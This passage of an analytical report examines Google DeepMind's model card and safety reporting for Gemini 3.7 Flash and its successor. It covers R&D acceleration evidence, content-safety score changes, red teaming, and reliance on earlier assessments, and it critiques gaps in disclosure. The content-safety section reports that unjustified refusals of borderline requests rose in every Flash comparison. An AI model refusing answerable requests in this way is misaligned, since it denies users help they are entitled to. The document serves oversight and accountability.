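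The inference is reasonable while scores are low, but scores have since risen. Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where 1 matches a solution written by a person. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Google still placed the model below the alert threshold but did not say where that threshold was.

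Google could well be right about that. RE-Bench tasks are short and have a clear measure of success, whereas a research team has to choose its own problems and may work on them for months. But an average score above the human solution's is hard to call low, so Google can no longer draw the inference it drew from low RE-Bench scores in 2025. The finding that Gemini 3.7 Flash cannot connect its tasks into a workflow is better evidence about automation than RE-Bench is, but it also leaves open how much the model could accelerate research.

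Google may have more direct evidence from its own use of models in research, such as how much time researchers save, how many more experiments they complete and whether new models are improving faster than before. The framework allows but doesn't require Google to use such evidence, and Google cites none in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card. This leaves the acceleration verdict with little support that readers can examine.

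In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind directly addressed whether AI research and development had accelerated, and found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. This finding also lends some support to the August verdict, because acceleration level 1 concerns actual progress and a large speed-up from Gemini 3.7 Flash might have begun to show by October. But two months is a short time to detect a change in the pace of research, and a smaller or slower effect could easily have been missed.

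## What the card takes from earlier cards, and what Gemini 3.8 Flash takes from it

Google refers readers to older models' cards for much of its description of Gemini 3.7 Flash. It also used the August assessment as its main evidence that the next model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was unlikely to reach any threshold. This avoids repetition, but readers have to check whether a statement about one model still holds for another.

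### Following one question back

Google describes the training data for Gemini 3.7 Flash in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which readers reach from the 3.7 card through three other cards. The 3.7 card refers them to the 3.6 card, which refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). That card refers them to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card.

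Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on text, code, images, audio and video. This data came from public datasets, web crawling, commercial licences, users of Google's products, Google's workforce and AI models. Google removed duplicates, followed websites' instructions to crawlers, and filtered out low-quality and harmful material.

Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ended in January 2025, but Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3.7 Flash a cutoff of March 2026, at least in some domains. Google must have added newer data, but it doesn't describe that data in any of the five cards. The new data may come from the same kinds of sources as before, but this is only an assumption.

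Google leaves several other questions about Gemini 3.7 Flash to the older cards.

| Question | Card with the answer | Answer, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Gemini 3 Pro | A "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token |
| Hardware and software | Gemini 3 Flash | Google's own TPU chips, with its JAX and ML Pathways software |
| Approach to safety evaluation | Gemini 3 Pro | Automated and human tests, red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews before release |
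| Safety policies | Gemini 3 Pro | Rules against child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus |
| Acceptable use | Gemini 3 Pro | Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy |

In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind listed jailbreaks and possible deterioration over many-turn conversations as the two main risks. The 3.6 card still had a risks section that referred back to this list through the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. Google dropped that section from the 3.7 card, which mentions jailbreaks but not long conversations, so even a reader who follows every reference in the 3.7 card could easily miss the second risk.

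### The content-safety scores

For ordinary harmful content, Google publishes only the changes in automated test scores, not the scores themselves. Compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse on text safety, tone when refusing, and unjustified refusals (refusing borderline requests it could have answered safely). It did slightly better on safety across languages, and its image score did not change. Google DeepMind describes the two models' performance as similar.

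The table compares these changes, in percentage points, with those for the other Flash models, including the next one, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) covers. A plus sign means a worse result in every column except tone.

| Comparison | Text safety | Multilingual safety | Image safety | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash vs 3 Flash | -3.9 | -2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
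| 3.6 Flash vs 3.5 Flash | -1.35 | -5.45 | 0 | -3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash vs 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | -0.48 | 0 | -0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash vs 3.7 Flash | -0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

The rows show trends that are hard to see in any single card. The multilingual changes from 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash add up to -5.45 - 0.48 + 5.4 = -0.53, so the newest model has lost nearly all of the improvement that Google reported in July. Unjustified refusals rose in all four comparisons, by about three points in total, though Google called them low each time. Text safety is still about 4.5 points better than in Gemini 3 Flash, despite the setback in 3.7 Flash.

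These totals are rough. Google warns in each card that it has improved its tests, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The July improvement and the September decline in multilingual safety may come from different prompts or automated graders. If Google gave 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash the same test, the gap could be larger than half a point or be reversed.

Without the underlying scores, it is also hard to tell how much a change matters. A rise of 1.17 points would more than double a failure rate of 1% but barely change one of 30%. Google gives no sample sizes or margins of error either, although it says it expects some variation. A footnote describes the tone changes as relative to Gemini 3 Flash, but the column heading in the 3.7 card names 3.6 Flash. The footnote is probably left over from the 3.5 card, where that comparison was correct.

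Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" false positives or not egregious. This is somewhat reassuring about the worst content, but an answer can break a policy without being egregious, and Google does not say how many of the flagged answers did. Its wording also varies with the direction of the change. In the 3.6 card, Google DeepMind wrote that the model "outperforms" its predecessor on multilingual safety after a 5.45-point improvement. In the 3.8 card, it called a decline of almost the same size a slight regression.

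### What the human testers found

Specialist teams also red-teamed the model by hand. According to the 3.6 card, these teams belong to Google's Trust & Safety organisation. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash met the required launch thresholds for child safety and performed as well as or better than 3.6 Flash on the content policies generally. The testers looked for problems outside those policies, comparing the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found no egregious concerns.

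The child-safety finding is the strongest because the model had to meet a standard set by expert teams. But Google does not publish that standard or the number of attempts or failures. The comparison with 3.6 Flash seems to conflict with the worse automated text score. Both could be right if most of the additional flagged answers were false positives, or if the human testers focused on more serious content.

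Google reused its wording about red teaming almost unchanged in the 3.8 card, even though the automated multilingual score had worsened by 5.4 points. Google does not say which languages the human testers used, so their result does little to explain that decline.

### How one model's safety verdict supports another's

Since November 2025, Google has alternated between running a full assessment of a model against its severe-risk thresholds and relying on those results for later models.

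| Model | Date | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Its own assessment |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro's results |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Its own assessment |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, plus extra cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, plus extra cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own assessment |
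| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash's results, plus checks for material change |

The argument for Gemini 3 Flash was the simplest. Google DeepMind considered the model less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, so it was unlikely to have reached a CCL if Gemini 3 Pro had not.

By July the argument had become harder to make. Google DeepMind still relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro as its "most generally capable model", but Gemini 3.6 Flash beat it on every performance test for which the 3.6 card listed both scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro, and 63.9% on MLE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering, compared with 42.6%. Google nonetheless concluded that the newer model had no material increase in the areas its framework covers.

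The earlier cards also lacked a verdict on the TCLs, which did not exist when Google assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. The TCLs were in force by the time Google released 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, but in those cards it gave a verdict only on the CCLs. The assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash added a TCL verdict for the Flash series and gave Google a more recent baseline for the next model.

### When a new version needs its own assessment

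For later versions of a model that has already had a full assessment, Google DeepMind applies a test with two conditions, and both have to hold before a new assessment becomes necessary:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

To decide, Google does a material capability change assessment, usually after a round of post-training. Staff consider the model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. They compare the model with the last version that had a full assessment, which in principle prevents a series of small changes from going unnoticed.

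Google gives no number for "material", and the second condition depends on what its own staff believe. A large gain on a coding benchmark therefore does not automatically lead to a new assessment. That is reasonable, because some gains have little to do with severe harm, but outsiders cannot apply the test themselves.

The card doesn't explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash got a full assessment. Google may have decided that the model met both conditions. Or an assessment may have been due, since Google DeepMind wrote in February that it tests models at fixed intervals as well as after a significant jump in capability.

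### Why Google did not reassess Gemini 3.8 Flash

Benchmark scores rose about half as much from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash as they did from 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash. The 3.8 Flash scores come from Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* and from Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, which reproduces figures from Google's launch table.

| Benchmark | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash |
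|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long software tasks) | 48.6% | 65.3% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (coding through a command line) | 78.0% | 85.8% | 89.4% |
| HLE-Verified (expert reasoning) | 51.2% | 53.6% | 54.9% |

The difference looks smaller if you count failures. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed about a third fewer DeepSWE tasks than its predecessor, and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed about a quarter fewer than 3.7 Flash. It is hard to see from these figures alone why only one of these steps would need a full assessment.

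In the launch post, Google advertised "substantial gains" over 3.7 Flash, but in the card, Google DeepMind said that the model had no "material increases in performance" in the framework's domains. Both statements can be true, since a model may get much better at legal or financial work without becoming more useful to an attacker. However, Google attributed the coding and reasoning gains partly to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity", one of the framework's domains, where 3.7 Flash had already crossed the alert threshold.

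That alert gives Google less reason to rely on the August results. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind reasoned that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the CCL. Google can assume this for manipulation and AI research, but not for CBRN and cyber. For those two, it needed separate evidence that 3.8 Flash had not moved much closer to the CCL.

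Google may have such evidence. It says that its "assessments" showed no material increase, but it does not name a test, give a score or state how large an increase would have been material. In the 3.5 and 3.6 cards, it at least reported additional cyber testing because earlier models had reached the alert. The 3.8 card has no such statement and does not mention the two alerts, so a reader has to go back to the 3.7 card to find them. Google's conclusion is also more cautious than in August, when it found that 3.7 Flash "did not reach" any threshold. It now says that 3.8 Flash is "unlikely to reach" one.

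### The Cyber variant and Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber alongside Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two share a core, but the Cyber variant has looser safeguards against cyber misuse. Only approved defenders can use it, through Google's Fairwind Program. According to Google, one of its teams used the variant to find a critical vulnerability in under two hours, a task that usually takes months.

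Google defines the cyber CCL without mitigations, so the variant's looser safeguards do not affect whether it reaches that level, but any extra cyber ability would. The 3.8 Flash card does not mention the variant, so its verdict may not apply to it. Google does not say in the launch post whether it used the framework's exception for small releases.

Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September, also went first to trusted cyber defenders. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that they would get a version without cyber guardrails. Google was still strengthening its safeguards for the broader release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October.

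Google assessed Argon separately instead of relying on Gemini 3.7 Flash. According to thezvi, the safety report ran to 217 pages and the card to 14. Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, only 4.2 points above 3.8 Flash, which was a smaller gain than the one Google had just treated as immaterial. But Google presented Argon as a new frontier model, not as another version of Gemini 3, so the two-part test did not apply.

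### When the report appeared

Google published the safety report on Gemini 3.7 Flash between two days and three weeks after releasing the model on 13 August. In a copy of the model card stored on 15 August, Google DeepMind said the report would follow "shortly". A copy stored on 3 September links to it. By then Google was launching 3.8 Flash, so people may have had little or no time to read the report before the next model came out.

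Google also added support for "agentic video understanding" to the card's description of the model between those dates. It left the publication date as August 2026 and did not list the changes, so readers can find them only by comparing the two copies.

The wait was longer than for Gemini 3 Pro, whose report was online by 19 November 2025, a day after that model's launch. It was shorter than some earlier delays, and customers at least had the verdicts on Gemini 3.7 Flash within days of its launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that this violated commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) set out a different schedule, with one detailed technical report per model family after general availability.

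The framework sets no deadline for these reports, but California law may set one for some of their contents. SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. In that report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may do this in a model card, so publishing a longer report later does not in itself break the law. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but Google does not disclose in the card how much computing it used to train Gemini 3.7 Flash.

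The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, deals mainly with reporting to regulators. For models with systemic risk, companies commit to giving the European Commission's AI Office a model report, normally by the time they put the model on the market. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Readers therefore can't tell from the date of Google's public link when, or whether, the AI Office received a report on Gemini 3.7 Flash.
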